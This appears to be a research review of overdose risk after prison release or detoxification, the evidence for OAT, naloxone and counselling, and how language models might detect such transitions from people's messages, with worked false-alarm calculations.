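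Few of the deaths appear to have been suicides. Coroners classed 1.3% of the drug deaths in the British files as intentional poisoning and 3.7% as poisoning of undetermined intent. The true share of suicides may be higher, because intent is hard to prove. Several people in Denver thought friends or acquaintances had overdosed on purpose, and some described overdose as a way out. Two people in Bristol linked their return to heroin with suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and one said "I don't care" about possibly dying. Someone in that state may have no plan to die and may leave no evidence of how they felt for a coroner to find.

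### How people talk about these moments

People in all five interview studies used the word "clean". It can refer to time in prison, detoxification or a break someone managed alone, and it doesn't reliably indicate low tolerance. One man in British Columbia said he had spent his whole sentence "clean", then said he had got onto methadone, which would have maintained his tolerance.

Interviewees also talked about coming out, getting out or going home, and one in Denver talked about going back to a "normal dosage". Many described the danger as something that happened to other people, such as "guys getting out of jail". Researchers had asked them about drugs or overdose, whereas someone writing to an assistant might mention only that they are back after a few months away.

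Many people already know that tolerance falls, but they may still expect to cope as they did before, or may not care at that moment whether they survive. Others don't know what an overdose looks like, and a warning about tolerance alone would not help them recognise one.

People who expect never to use again may see no reason to listen to a warning. In *Perceptions of extended-release naltrexone, methadone, and buprenorphine treatments following release from jail*, people leaving New York jails often credited willpower more than medication with preventing a return to use. The ombudsman found that many of the prisoners who had worked with drug services were confident they would stay off drugs but relapsed quickly after release.

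## What lowers the risk in trials and treatment comparisons

Opioid agonist treatment (OAT) has the best evidence of preventing deaths after a transition, although patients' own choices complicate the studies of people leaving prison. Take-home naloxone comes second because it reverses overdoses, but it is uncertain how many deaths programmes prevent by handing it out. Overdose education and counselling come third. They improve knowledge, but the larger randomised trials have not found that they reduce overdoses. Apps, automated calls and phone lines for people who use alone come last because very little research has measured their effect on overdoses.

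### Leaving prison on methadone or buprenorphine

In the linked English records, the Department of Health and Social Care grouped 61,322 prison spells of people in treatment for opiates by whether the person received OST (the British term for OAT) on the last day of the spell.

| Within four weeks of release | OST on the last day (46,214 spells) | No OST on the last day (15,108 spells) |
|---|---|---|
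| Drug-related deaths | 54 (1 in 860) | 40 (1 in 380) |
| Deaths from all causes | 75 (1 in 620) | 53 (1 in 290) |
| Returns to prison | 9,550 (20.7%) | 2,707 (17.9%) |

After adjustment for age, sex, offence, injecting history and other recorded differences, the risk of drug-related death was 54% lower with OST (confidence interval 30% to 70%). If OST caused the whole difference, it would prevent about one drug-related death for every 700 people who would otherwise have left prison without it. The report's summary also gives a 19% higher risk of returning to prison with OST, but its adjusted model gives 16%. The 19% seems to come from two percentages in the text, 20.3% and 17.0%, which do not match the counts printed beside them.

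Earlier estimates of the benefit were larger. The department cites a 2017 English study by Marsden and colleagues, in which OST in prison was associated with 75% fewer deaths from all causes and 85% fewer fatal drug poisonings in the first month after release. A 2024 review in *The Lancet Public Health* covered 126 studies of 18 kinds of programme for people who had been in prison. According to *Access to opioid treatments in prisons saves lives*, a press release from NDARC, the Australian research centre that led the review, OAT reduced the risk of death by about 75% in prison and afterwards, with a particularly strong effect in the first four weeks after release.

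The new English intervals exclude both the 75% and the 85% reductions. The department matched previous research's definition of OST as closely as it could, so the definition is unlikely to explain the difference. The patients, the drug supply and the size of the comparison group could all have changed since the earlier study. For someone leaving an English prison today, a halving of risk is the safer estimate.

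Trace (2026), chief executive of the Forward Trust, which works with drug users in prisons, estimates that OST prevents just over 20 deaths a year in the four weeks after release. He calls this important but small compared with more than 5,000 drug-related deaths a year. His estimate covers people who already receive OST. Offering it to everyone in the comparison group would have prevented about 22 more drug-related deaths over the whole study, or five a year, if they had all accepted and the effect is causal.

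### Who stays on treatment until release

The comparison group is mixed. In 7,822 of its 15,108 spells, the person had received OST earlier in custody and then stopped. Some of these people had completed a planned detoxification and meant to stay off drugs, while others had stopped the prescription because they preferred illicit drugs. Trace argues that those who keep taking OST until release may be the more stable patients, who would have used drugs less recklessly anyway.

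The department had no data on patterns of drug use, other health problems or differences between prisons. Its technical report warns against treating the association as cause and effect, but the main report concludes that the finding "emphasises the effectiveness of OST".

The figures on return to prison count against Trace's explanation. More stable patients should go back to prison less often, but people on OST went back more often, even after adjustment for offence and injecting history. They may have had more severe addictions, in which case the comparison would understate the benefit of OST. People back in prison are also not at risk of overdosing outside, but the return rates differed by less than three percentage points, which is far too little to halve the death rate.

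To explain the whole result, an unrecorded factor would need a risk ratio of about 3.8 with both OST and drug-related death, or 2.2 to explain the weaker end of the interval. These figures were calculated with the formula that Sun and colleagues applied to buprenorphine. A history of injecting, which the model adjusted for, had a ratio of 2.23 with drug-related death. Planning to use on the first night could be at least as strong a factor, so unrecorded differences may explain some of the apparent benefit, though probably not all of it.

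The model also adjusted for whether people started community treatment within a week of release. Leaving prison on OST presumably makes an early start more likely, so the adjustment may hide part of the benefit. People who started within a week were 34% less likely to return to prison, but this comparison is partly circular, because somebody who was back in custody on the third day had little chance to start.

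Evidence from Scotland compares periods before and after prisons introduced OST, which avoids the problem of patients' choices. *A scoping review of factors that influence opioid overdose prevention* reports that drug-related deaths in the 12 weeks after release fell from 3.8 to 2.2 per 1,000 releases. The share of those deaths in the first 14 days stayed about the same, so early deaths also fell by about two fifths. The unchanged share therefore doesn't support the review's suggestion that OST in prison does not reduce early deaths. Other changes over the same years could have contributed to the fall.

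This evidence does not settle whether prisons should restart OST shortly before release for someone who has been off opioids for months. Trace cautions against doing so as a general rule, and the English analysis did not examine such restarts separately. It also left out long-acting buprenorphine injections because too few people received them.

### The N-ALIVE trial of naloxone on release

A randomised trial of naloxone would have removed the problem that people who choose treatment may differ from those who don't. *Randomized controlled pilot trial of naloxone‐on‐release to prevent post‐prison opioid overdose deaths* (Parmar, Strang and colleagues, 2016) reports the pilot for such a trial, called N-ALIVE. Prisoners in England who had injected heroin received a sealed pack as they left prison, and half the packs contained a syringe of naloxone. The packs looked and sounded alike, so neither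 staff nor prisoners knew which ones contained naloxone until the prisoners opened them outside.

The planners assumed that someone else would be present at 80% of overdoses, that 75% of people would be carrying their naloxone in the first four weeks, and that a bystander would manage to use it half the time. The expected reduction in deaths was therefore:

0.80 × 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.30, or 30%

The full trial needed 56,000 participants to detect an effect of that size. The pilot randomised 1,685 between May 2012 and December 2014 and then stopped early.

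The trial stopped because most of the naloxone went to other people. Participants who had returned to prison filled in a questionnaire, and of the 112 in the naloxone group, 16 said their naloxone had saved someone else and five said it had saved them. Records from Scotland showed a similar pattern. A trial that counted deaths only among participants would have missed most of the lives saved. Some of those rescued might have been in the control group, which would have made naloxone look less effective than it was.

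Bird, Strang and colleagues (2017), in *External data required timely response by the Trial Steering-Data Monitoring Committee*, describe the debate over whether to continue a randomised trial of naloxone for prisoners. England had no national naloxone programme, so stopping the trial would probably mean that no prisoner received naloxone, while continuing would provide it to half the participants. But the committee's main duty was to the participants, and the investigators had promised to tell them if the full trial could not go ahead. The committee ended randomisation and recommended that prisons offer naloxone to every participant still in custody.

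The pilot can't show whether giving people naloxone on release from prison prevents deaths. Five participants died of drug-related causes within 12 weeks, while the planners had expected nearly ten if naloxone had no effect. Four of the five were in the naloxone group, but two of them had left prison without their pack. Across the trial, 19% of released participants never received a pack.

The questionnaires also provide some evidence on whether carrying naloxone encourages riskier drug use. In the first fortnight, 58% of respondents in the naloxone group reported injecting, compared with 43% in the control group, but overall scores for risky behaviour were similar. Only 14% of released participants returned a questionnaire, and all of them were back in prison, so the two groups of respondents may have differed in ways that randomisation would normally prevent.

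Respondents had witnessed 61 overdoses, nine of them fatal. That is about 15%, compared with 6% in an earlier synthesis of witnessed overdoses. Parmar and colleagues suggest that overdoses among people recently out of prison may be fatal more often, though chance could also explain the difference.

### Scotland before and after its naloxone programme

Scotland began supplying naloxone in the community and to people leaving prison in January 2011. Bird, McAuley and colleagues (2016), in *Effectiveness of Scotland's National Naloxone Programme for reducing opioid‐related deaths*, measured the share of opioid deaths that occurred within four weeks of release from prison.

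| Period | Naloxone kits issued | Opioid deaths | Within four weeks of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2010 | Before the programme | 1,970 | 193 (9.8%) |
| 2011 | 2,487 | 430 | 36 (8.4%) |
| 2012 | 3,878 | 399 | 22 (5.5%) |
| 2013 | 5,533 | 383 | 18 (4.7%) |

Over the three years of the programme, an average of 6.3% of opioid deaths occurred soon after release, a fall of 36%. The share fell mainly because deaths soon after release dropped from about 39 a year to 25, while total opioid deaths rose slightly, from 394 a year to 404. Bird, McAuley and colleagues estimate that there were 42 fewer deaths soon after release than expected, with a range of 19 to 65.

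The rising age of the people who died explains part of the fall. People under 35 made up 53% of opioid deaths before the programme and 39% afterwards, and their deaths were more likely than those of older people to follow release from prison. If the share of deaths that followed release had stayed the same within each age group, the change in ages alone would have reduced the overall share from 9.8% to 9.1%, which is about a fifth of the actual fall.

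Scotland also introduced a presumption against prison sentences of up to three months in February 2011, which may have changed who was leaving prison. A longer trend may have contributed, since Roberts and colleagues found that the share of drug deaths following recent release had declined across the United Kingdom over three decades. But the share of opioid deaths following discharge from hospital barely changed, from 9.2% to 8.7%. This contrast supports the idea that naloxone helped, because every Scottish prison offered it on release, while Bird, McAuley and colleagues were still urging hospital doctors to prescribe it.

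A review of naloxone in prisons, *Effectiveness, acceptability, and feasibility of naloxone in carceral settings*, reports that overdose deaths in Scotland fell from 10% to 5% over six years. Those percentages appear to be the share of deaths that followed release from prison. Total drug-related deaths, however, rose from about 500 a year before the naloxone programme to 1,330 in 2021, according to *Assessing the reach and engagement with the 'How To Save A Life'*, a study of a Scottish media campaign.

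*Effectiveness of naloxone distribution in community settings to reduce opioid overdose deaths*, a systematic review, describes a Massachusetts study that compared communities by how many people had received overdose training and naloxone. Death rates were 27% lower in communities where a small number of people had received them than in those where nobody had, and 46% lower where more people had. The researchers adjusted for population and drug use, but communities that organise naloxone programmes may also do other things that reduce deaths.

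In the English linked records, having take-home naloxone was not significantly associated with deaths after release. This is weak evidence against take-home naloxone, because only 128 people in the analysis died and a kit often saves someone other than its owner.

### Education improves knowledge

Around 2010, drug services in Catalonia began teaching people who injected opioids what causes an overdose and how to respond. Espelt, Bosque-Prous and colleagues (2017), in *Is systematic training in opioid overdose prevention effective?*, interviewed 725 people before the programme and a different group of 722 afterwards. Asked to list the causes of overdose, 11.7% of untrained people interviewed before the programme mentioned reduced tolerance, compared with 27.7% of those who had taken the new course. Trained people were also much less likely to suggest putting the person in a shower, a common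 but useless response.

Even after the course, more than seven in ten people did not think of tolerance unprompted. Barcelona had 27 fewer fatal overdoses in 2013 and 2014 than expected from the earlier trend, but the courses also gave out naloxone, so the difference can't be credited to knowledge alone.

Overdose education can also work without a teacher. *Randomized controlled trial of a computerized opioid overdose education intervention* (Dunn, Yepez-Laubach and colleagues, 2017) is one of the few trials involving people at a transition. It compared a computer course with a pamphlet among 76 people in detoxification, far too few to detect a difference in deaths. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Low-Cost Intervention Reduces Risk of Opioid Overdose* reports that a 33-slide online tutorial, from researchers at the same university, improved knowledge and reduced risky behaviour such as using alone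 or mixing opioids with alcohol. Safer behaviour is a more useful outcome than knowledge, but it is not a direct measure of overdoses.

### Trials that counted overdoses

In a pilot trial in San Francisco, people who had survived an overdose met a counsellor for 45 minutes every four months (Coffin, Santos and colleagues, 2017, *Behavioral intervention to reduce opioid overdose among high-risk persons*). The counsellor went over the causes of overdose, discussed overdoses the person had experienced or seen, recommended methadone or buprenorphine, and helped them plan how to avoid another. The control group received an information packet and an offer of referrals. A larger trial, *Repeated-dose behavioral intervention to reduce opioid overdose among overdose survivors* (2025), tested the same programme, called REBOOT, in San Francisco and Boston.

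Two other trials combined conversation with practical supplies. Marshall, Yi and colleagues, in *A fentanyl overdose prevention intervention involving distribution of fentanyl test strips*, added counselling and strips that detect fentanyl in a drug sample. *The Emergency Department as an Opportunity for Naloxone Distribution* summarises a trial in which Banta-Green and colleagues gave patients at two hospitals a 30-minute session and naloxone.

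| Trial | People | Comparison group received | Effect on overdoses (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| REBOOT pilot | 63 | Information and referrals | Risk ratio 0.62 (0.41–0.92) |
| REBOOT | 268 | Comparable attention without the programme | Risk ratio 0.94 (0.79–1.11) |
| Counselling and test strips | 487 | Standard overdose and naloxone education | Hazard ratio 1.27 (0.79–2.02) |
| Emergency department session and naloxone | 241 | Usual care | No significant difference |

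A ratio below 1 favours the programme. Only the smallest trial, a pilot, found a significant benefit, and the larger trial of the same counselling did not confirm it. The pilot's groups did not differ in days of opioid use, time in treatment or carrying naloxone, so it was already unclear how counselling had reduced overdoses. Fentanyl may also help explain the different results. A third of the pilot's participants had used it in the previous four months, whereas 95% of those in the larger trial had used it at some point.

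In the trial of test strips, 19.8% of the counselling group had a non-fatal overdose, compared with 14.7% of the control group. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it is not evidence that the strips prevented overdoses. *Fentanyl test strip use and overdose risk reduction behaviors* (Vickers-Smith, Gelberg and colleagues, 2025) followed people who did and did not use strips. Those who used them took more precautions but had no fewer overdoses.

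REBOOT also did not increase the share of people who personally helped when they saw an overdose. *Witnessed overdose history and response among overdose survivors who use non-prescribed opioids* (2025) reports that somebody responded in 94% of the 597 overdoses participants witnessed, so there was little left to improve. Broader programmes for offenders who use drugs have also had modest results. *Are Non-Pharmacological Interventions Effective in Reducing Drug Use and Criminality?* found 43 trials from 2004 to 2014. Across those that measured drug use, programmes without medication reduced it by about 10%, a borderline result.

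### Follow-up by phone and app, and lines for people who use alone

People are hard to reach after they leave prison. The N-ALIVE researchers expected to interview 195 participants by phone in the first month after release but interviewed 81, even though more than half of all participants had agreed to a possible call.

People already in treatment are easier to reach. *Technology-Assisted Buprenorphine Treatment in Rural and Nonrural Settings* describes two randomised trials that combined buprenorphine with a portable device, automated phone calls and lessons on overdose. In one trial, participants scored 76% on a test of overdose knowledge before the lesson, and their scores rose and stayed higher throughout the study. In the other, participants completed 92.5% of the automated calls, which averaged just over a minute. But when researchers asked 23 participants which part had helped most,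 19 chose buprenorphine. The trials show that people will answer short automated calls, but the trials can't separate the effect of the calls from that of the medication.

The evidence for apps is weaker. American regulators authorised reSET-O, an app for people taking buprenorphine, in 2018. *Digital Mental Health*, a review of such products, describes a study of 3,144 users that had no control group. In the last four weeks, 66% were abstinent if the researchers counted missing results as drug use, and 91% if they left those results out. The developer paid for the main studies. Trials testing whether text messages or apps reduce overdoses after release or detoxification appear to be lacking.

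Phone lines can help people who use drugs alone, with nobody there to give them naloxone. An operator stays on the line while the caller uses, and sends help if the caller stops responding. In N-ALIVE, 26% of questionnaire respondents had injected alone in the first fortnight after release from prison, on an average of about six days. Among overdose survivors in Reed, McMahan and colleagues' *A Comparison of Opioid Overdose Risk Behaviors by Race and Ethnicity* (2026), more than a fifth of each racial or ethnic group used opioids alone.

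Ten of the N-ALIVE respondents had overdosed in their first fortnight after release, nine of them with someone present. People who overdose alone are less likely to survive and fill in a questionnaire, so overdosing alone may be more common than these answers suggest. A phone line whose operator can send help could plausibly save some people who overdose alone, but no randomised trial appears to have tested whether these lines reduce deaths. Fentanyl can kill within minutes, so help may arrive too late even if the operator acts at once.

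### How much is known about advice alone

Overdose counselling is the nearest human equivalent of what an assistant does, and the best trial of it, REBOOT, found no significant benefit. A large effect is unlikely, since the interval for having any overdose excludes a reduction of more than about 21%, though the interval for the total number of overdoses still allows a reduction of up to 40%. Participants received up to four sessions with a person trained to deliver them, which is much more than the few paragraphs of text an assistant provides.

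But REBOOT may have tested advice on the people who stood to gain least from it. All participants had already received naloxone and were still using opioids. People who use regularly keep much of their tolerance, so a warning about losing it matters less to them than to someone who has just left detoxification. Participants who had not overdosed in the four months before joining had 30% fewer overdoses with counselling than without it. The researchers ran that analysis after seeing the main results, so a new trial is needed to confirm the finding.

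REBOOT also did not show that advice helps by steering people towards treatment. The counselling group spent slightly less time in treatment and off opioids than the control group, but the difference was not quite significant. Information about OAT and naloxone is still worth giving because both have better evidence than advice does, but these trials do not show that a conversation leads more people to use them.

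A trial testing whether advice reduces deaths after release from prison would have to be enormous. The N-ALIVE planners calculated that they needed 56,000 participants to detect a 30% reduction, assuming that 1 in 200 would die of drug-related causes within four weeks. Among people in treatment for opiates in English prisons, the figure is now about 1 in 650, so detecting the same reduction would take roughly 180,000 releases. Even if everyone in this group took part on release, recruitment would take about 12 years.

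## Detecting a transition from what people write

A warning about lost tolerance helps only the people it applies to, so an assistant first has to recognise them from what they write. Some people state the transition outright, such as a man who writes that he left prison on Tuesday and used heroin before he went in. If he writes only that he is finally home and wonders whether his old dealer's heroin has changed, the assistant has to infer that he has been away and may have stopped using. Predicting whether he will overdose is much harder, because an overdose is a rare future event that depends on things he may not mention or know, such as what the dealer is selling and whether anyone will be with him.

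Researchers have studied all of these tasks, but mostly with forum posts, medical notes and phone surveys rather than conversations with assistants. Success at one task is not evidence of success at another.

### Sorting forum posts by stage

Early studies sorted posts by the writer's stage of drug use. In 2015, MacLean and colleagues built a model that classed members of an online forum as using, withdrawing or recovering. *Identifying Self-Disclosures of Use, Misuse and Addiction in Community-based Social Media Posts* (Yang, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2023) used six categories: medical use, misuse, addiction, recovery, relapse and not using. The roughly 2,500 posts came from Reddit forums about opioids and other drugs. Trained crowd workers labelled most of them. Addiction researchers labelled several hundred more, and nearly all of the posts they labelled were used as a test set.

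Even the researchers often disagreed about how to categorise posts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.46 among four of them on the first batch of posts and 0.62 between two of them on the second. Always guessing the most common category would have been right for 35% of the test posts. GPT-4, given 13 worked examples, was right for 55%, and a smaller model that Yang and colleagues trained on nearly 2,000 labelled posts was right for 71%.

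Those models are now obsolete, but part of the difficulty came from the posts. The trained model was right 93% of the time when all the experts had agreed on a label, and 60% of the time when they had not. A newer model should classify the clear posts at least as accurately, but it cannot recover information that the writer left out.

The trained model labelled 20% of the "not using" posts as misuse and another 14% as addiction, but it rarely labelled misuse or addiction as "not using". When Yang and colleagues examined the "not using" posts that a version of this model got wrong, 58% were questions about drugs. This matters for assistants because most of the messages people send them are questions. Someone who asks whether two drugs are safe together may be planning to take them, worrying about a friend or revising for a nursing exam. The model also mistook recovery for addiction, and in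 nearly half of those cases the writer was describing a craving. People who have stopped using opioids often still crave them, and their tolerance has fallen.

Stages are also a poor match for transitions. One post that Yang and colleagues give as an example of addiction comes from someone in methadone withdrawal who wants to get back into a clinic. The label is reasonable, but it does not show that the writer seems to have recently lost treatment.

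*Language, Social Support, and Recovery-Stage Transitions in Opioid Use Disorder on Reddit* (Yu, Chen and Chi, 2026) classified 32,810 posts from a forum for people recovering from opioid addiction into five categories: addiction, less than a month of abstinence, one month to five years, more than five years, and unknown. The paper reports F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases found, and are high only if both are high. The model was weakest for the first month of abstinence, which includes people who have just finished detoxification. It scored 0.69 for that stage, compared with 0.89 for addiction and for both later stages of abstinence. The one-month-to-five-years stage also groups someone five weeks into abstinence with someone four years into it, although both may have lost their tolerance.

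### Words with more than one meaning

Before an assistant can notice a transition, it has to understand that the conversation is about opioids. Older programs searched for words on a list, which works badly for slang. In *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media*, Carpenter, Samori and colleagues (2026) collected 5,895 tweets containing "smack", which can mean heroin or a blow, and only 28 of them were about opioids.

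| Model | Opioid tweets found (of 28) | Other tweets flagged | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 23 | 9 | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 25 | 5 | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 | 8 | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 45 | 38% |

Gemini found the most opioid tweets but also raised by far the most false alarms. More than half of its false alarms, and all of GPT-5's, were tweets that the human labeller had marked as unsure. Newer versions have since replaced all four models, so the exact scores are out of date, but any detector involves the same trade-off between missing cases and raising false alarms.

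Carpenter and colleagues replaced the drug words in 160 tweets with Pokémon names to imitate slang too new for a model to have seen. On average, the models still recognised 59% of the opioid tweets from context, and 98% of their flags were correct. A word list can't detect new slang until someone adds it.

It is harder to tell whether someone is using opioids than whether they are writing about opioids. On the 100 tweets that Carpenter and colleagues used to refine their instructions, GPT-4 identified every tweet about opioids and wrongly flagged none. When they asked it to identify direct opioid use instead, it wrongly flagged 16% of the tweets that didn't indicate such use. The researchers conclude that no method of text analysis can accurately detect from someone's posts whether they use opioids, since anything posted online may be untrue.

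Words about prison cause similar trouble. Huang, Socrates and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying incarceration status in the electronic health record using large language models*, examined 1,000 notes from American emergency departments, each containing a word such as "jail", "parole" or "convict". Only 559 showed that the patient had ever been incarcerated. Others concerned a relative's imprisonment or an "incarcerated hernia", in which tissue is trapped in the wall of the abdomen.

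GPT-4 identified every patient with a history of incarceration in the test notes, but it also flagged 39% of the notes without one. Two smaller models trained for the task had F1 scores of only about 0.68 for detecting recent release, which Huang and colleagues defined as release within the past six months. The risk of overdose is highest in the first days or weeks after release, so someone correctly labelled as recently released could already be well past that period.

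### Messages that could mean several things

"Just got out" could refer to prison, hospital, detoxification, the army or a bad relationship. Other details, such as a parole officer or a discharge letter, often make the meaning clear. When there are none, a more capable model doesn't help, because the information isn't in the text. A program that sorts forum posts has to guess, but an assistant can ask the person where they were.

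"30 days clean" gives a length of time but leaves out what the writer stopped taking and how. It might mean a month without alcohol, a month in jail or a month on methadone, so it is a poor guide to tolerance. It also doesn't show whether the person is tempted to use or just proud of the month. Day 30 falls near the border between two of the stages that Yu and colleagues used, but no particular change in tolerance happens on that day.

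A transition can be easy to miss even when someone states it plainly. For example, someone might ask for help with an email to their manager about double shifts and add that they haven't made it to the methadone clinic since last Monday. The message shows a gap in treatment, but readers will recognise the danger only if they know that tolerance falls when doses stop. A search for words like "overdose" or "relapse" would miss this message. The forum studies didn't test asides like this one, because their posts came from communities where drugs were already the subject.

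Some posts describe a relative's transition rather than the writer's. A mother might write that her son comes home from prison on Friday and she is frightened he will go back to heroin. Yang and colleagues would label her post "not using" because their labels describe the writer, so a model that flagged it would be scored as wrong. An assistant would be right to flag it, as long as it attributed the transition to the son, because she may be the only person in the house who could give him naloxone. If the assistant treated her as the person who used heroin, it would insult her and she would probably stop paying attention.

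Fiction can contain all the details of a true disclosure. A novelist may ask what would happen to a character who injects heroin on her first night out of jail, and someone planning to do this herself could ask the same question. Most people who say they are writing a novel probably are, but some may find it easier to ask about themselves through a character. Song lyrics are ambiguous too. Carpenter and colleagues describe a tweet that quoted a song about lean, a drink containing codeine. GPT-4 and Gemini labelled it opioid-related, while GPT-5 and Claude did not, and it isn't obvious which pair was right.

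### Forecasting a lapse or dropout

Some researchers have tried to detect early when people are struggling or about to struggle. In *Detecting Recovery Problems Just in Time*, Kornfield, Sarma and colleagues (2018) studied a discussion forum in a phone app for people recovering from addiction. They trained a program on messages from people who had left alcohol treatment, then tested it on 800 messages from a second group, some of whom used other drugs. They defined a "problem" as anything that threatened the writer's recovery or well-being, including cravings, debt, court cases and poor sleep.

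The program flagged 88% of the messages that described a problem (its sensitivity) and left 82% of the rest unflagged (its specificity). Only 127 of the 800 messages described a problem, so the program flagged 112 of these along with about 121 others, which means 48% of the flagged messages described a problem (its positive predictive value). That was acceptable in this forum because staff read each flagged message before deciding whether to reply, and they told the researchers that they would rather check a harmless message than miss a serious one. With a general-purpose assistant, usually no member of staff checks the flag before the person receives a reply.

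Yu and colleagues tried to predict from a single post whether the person would progress, stay at the same stage or suffer a setback by their next post. Their best model had an average F1 of 0.59, compared with 0.44 for always predicting no change. For setbacks, its F1 was only 0.33. About 30% of the setbacks it predicted were real, and it missed nearly two thirds of those that occurred. Two language models given instructions but no training for the task did worse than always predicting no change. Both were small open models, much less capable than those behind current assistants, so their results don't show how well a leading model would do.

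People whose next post showed a setback had used slightly more positive words and slightly fewer negative ones than people whose next post showed progress. This is a reason not to take a cheerful message as a sign of safety.

Forecasts improve when people answer regular questions. In *Forecasting alcohol lapse risk up to two weeks in advance*, Wyant, Fronk and colleagues (2026) sent four short surveys a day for up to three months to 151 people who had recently stopped drinking. The surveys asked about cravings, stress, mood, risky situations and any drinking. Wyant and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen day with a lapse higher than one without. Guessing would give 0.5. The AUC was 0.91 for the next day and 0.85 for a day two weeks ahead.

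Past drinking was the strongest predictor overall, so the models did best with people who had already lapsed. For a first lapse, the AUC was only 0.78–0.79. With opioids, lost tolerance matters most at the first return to use. Accuracy was also lower for women and for participants who were Hispanic or not White, although the latter group had only 20 people. Wyant and colleagues advise against turning the scores into a yes-or-no label, which they think would be less useful to patients and might harm them.

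The figure is even higher in a 2025 study of 62 people taking buprenorphine, summarised in Recovery Research Institute's *Artificial intelligence and smartphones for predicting opioid use outcomes*. Models forecast the next day's opioid use with an AUC of up to 0.97. The best predictor was drug use in the previous hour, which is useful to a clinic but identifies people who have already returned to use. The researchers also counted every missed report as opioid use, so a model could score well partly by predicting who would skip a survey. Other models forecast who would drop out of treatment, with an AUC of up to 0.89.

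Ordinary writing may contain some of the same information if there is enough of it. NIDA IRP's *Hot Off the Press* (2023) describes a study that used people's past Facebook posts and a clinical assessment at the start of treatment to score their risk of dropping out. After 90 days, nearly 80% of those with low scores were still in treatment, compared with 20% of those with high scores. The participants had given the researchers access to their accounts. Only 269 of the 504 recruits had written enough to analyse, according to Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *AI-based analysis of social media language predicts addiction treatment dropout*. Their programmes did not use medication, so dropping out did not mean losing methadone or buprenorphine.

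### Predicting an overdose

The models that predict overdoses use medical records or insurance claims, which list prescriptions, diagnoses and earlier overdoses. Ramírez Medina, Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues (2025, *A systematic review of machine learning applications*) found 44 models of opioid-related harm, eight of which predicted overdose. Those eight had AUCs from 0.83 to 0.95, but researchers had tested only one on patients outside the original data. Of all the studies in the review, 41% did not report whether predicted risks matched observed rates.

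Simple rules can do far worse. *Protocol for a Single-Arm Pilot Clinical Trial* cites evidence that the criteria used by the US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services missed 70% of the people who overdosed.

A model with a high AUC can also produce many false alarms. *Developing and Validating a Machine Learning Algorithm* describes a model that predicts which patients will develop opioid use disorder. Its AUC was 0.76 in patients from outside the original data. Of the tenth of patients with the highest scores, 2.5% developed the disorder. That was more than four times the average rate of 0.58%, but 39 out of 40 patients in this high-scoring group did not develop the disorder in the period studied.

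An assistant usually has less information than these models use. A conversation rarely includes a full medical history, and the person may not know how strong the drugs they buy next will be. Even an assistant that recognised every transition perfectly would not be predicting deaths. If everyone it identified had the same risk as people treated for opiates in English prisons, about one in 650 would die of drug-related causes within four weeks.

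### Counting the false alarms

To see how these rates combine, suppose 100,000 people each have one conversation with an assistant about opioids, and 2% of those conversations involve a transition. Suppose also that the detector has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, which is better than the forum program's performance.

| | Transition | No transition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,800 | 4,900 | 6,700 |
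| Not flagged | 200 | 93,100 | 93,300 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

The positive predictive value is 1,800 ÷ 6,700, or 27%. Nearly three out of four flags are wrong, even though the detector classifies about 95% of all conversations correctly. Most of the false alarms arise because so many conversations contain no transition.

If one in 650 of the 1,800 people correctly flagged dies of drug-related causes within four weeks, that is about 2.8 deaths, or one for about every 2,400 flags. The English rate may be too high or too low for people leaving detoxification or methadone treatment, and for places with a different drug supply. Some people flagged wrongly will also use opioids, and the calculation leaves out their risk.

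At that rate, adding a sentence about tolerance is reasonable. It takes a few seconds to read and does little harm to someone it doesn't apply to, provided it isn't worded as an accusation. The benefit is also small. If the sentence prevented a tenth of the deaths, which no trial has shown, it would save one life for every 24,000 flags.

An emergency call is not justified. The assistant would send help to 6,700 people, 4,900 of whom had not been through a transition. Most of the others would be in no immediate danger when the ambulance arrived, and the few who died might do so days or weeks later. People who learned that mentioning prison could bring the emergency services to their door would have good reason to stop mentioning it. This reasoning doesn't apply when someone writes that a friend has turned blue and won't wake up, because they are reporting an emergency that is already happening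 and doesn't have to be predicted.

Because the warning is only one sentence, an assistant could skip detection and show it to all 100,000 people. That would reach the 200 people the detector missed, but it would also show the warning to 98,000 people who had not been through a transition. Many of them would be asking about pain relief after surgery or a relative's cancer treatment, and people may stop reading a warning that appears every time.

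The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Correct flags | False flags | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,800 | 4,900 | 27% |
| Sensitivity rises to 100% | 2,000 | 4,900 | 29% |
| Specificity rises to 99% | 1,800 | 980 | 65% |
| Transitions occur in 0.5% of conversations | 450 | 4,975 | 8% |
| Transitions occur in 10% of conversations | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% |
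| Detector flags only stated transitions (sensitivity 50%, specificity 99.9%) | 1,000 | 98 | 91% |

Cutting false alarms raises the predictive value a great deal, while catching the last few missed cases barely changes it. The same detector's alerts would also be far more reliable in an app for people leaving treatment, where transitions are common, than in a general-purpose assistant.

In the last row, the detector relies on what people state. Nine out of ten flags would be right, but it would miss half of the transitions. Asking a question could recover some of these without guessing. If a person answers that they came out of detoxification on Monday, the transition is stated and no longer has to be inferred. But some people won't answer, and others won't tell the truth.

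### What memory between sessions changes

Some assistants can remember earlier conversations. Suppose a woman mentions in early March that she starts detoxification the following Monday. Three weeks later, she opens a new conversation and asks only whether she can drink alcohol with the painkillers she used to take. This looks like a routine question about mixing drugs, but an assistant that remembers the earlier conversation could recognise that she may have lost much of her tolerance. She had only described a plan, however, and may never have gone, so the assistant is still inferring the transition until she confirms it.

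Developers have begun to build memory into addiction support tools. In *ChatThero*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that remembers earlier sessions and offers support based on established talking therapies. They trained it on simulated patients with profiles drawn from online recovery communities. When they added outside pressures to these patients' lives, setbacks resembling relapse became more common. The simulation can't show whether an agent that remembers a transition would make a real person safer.

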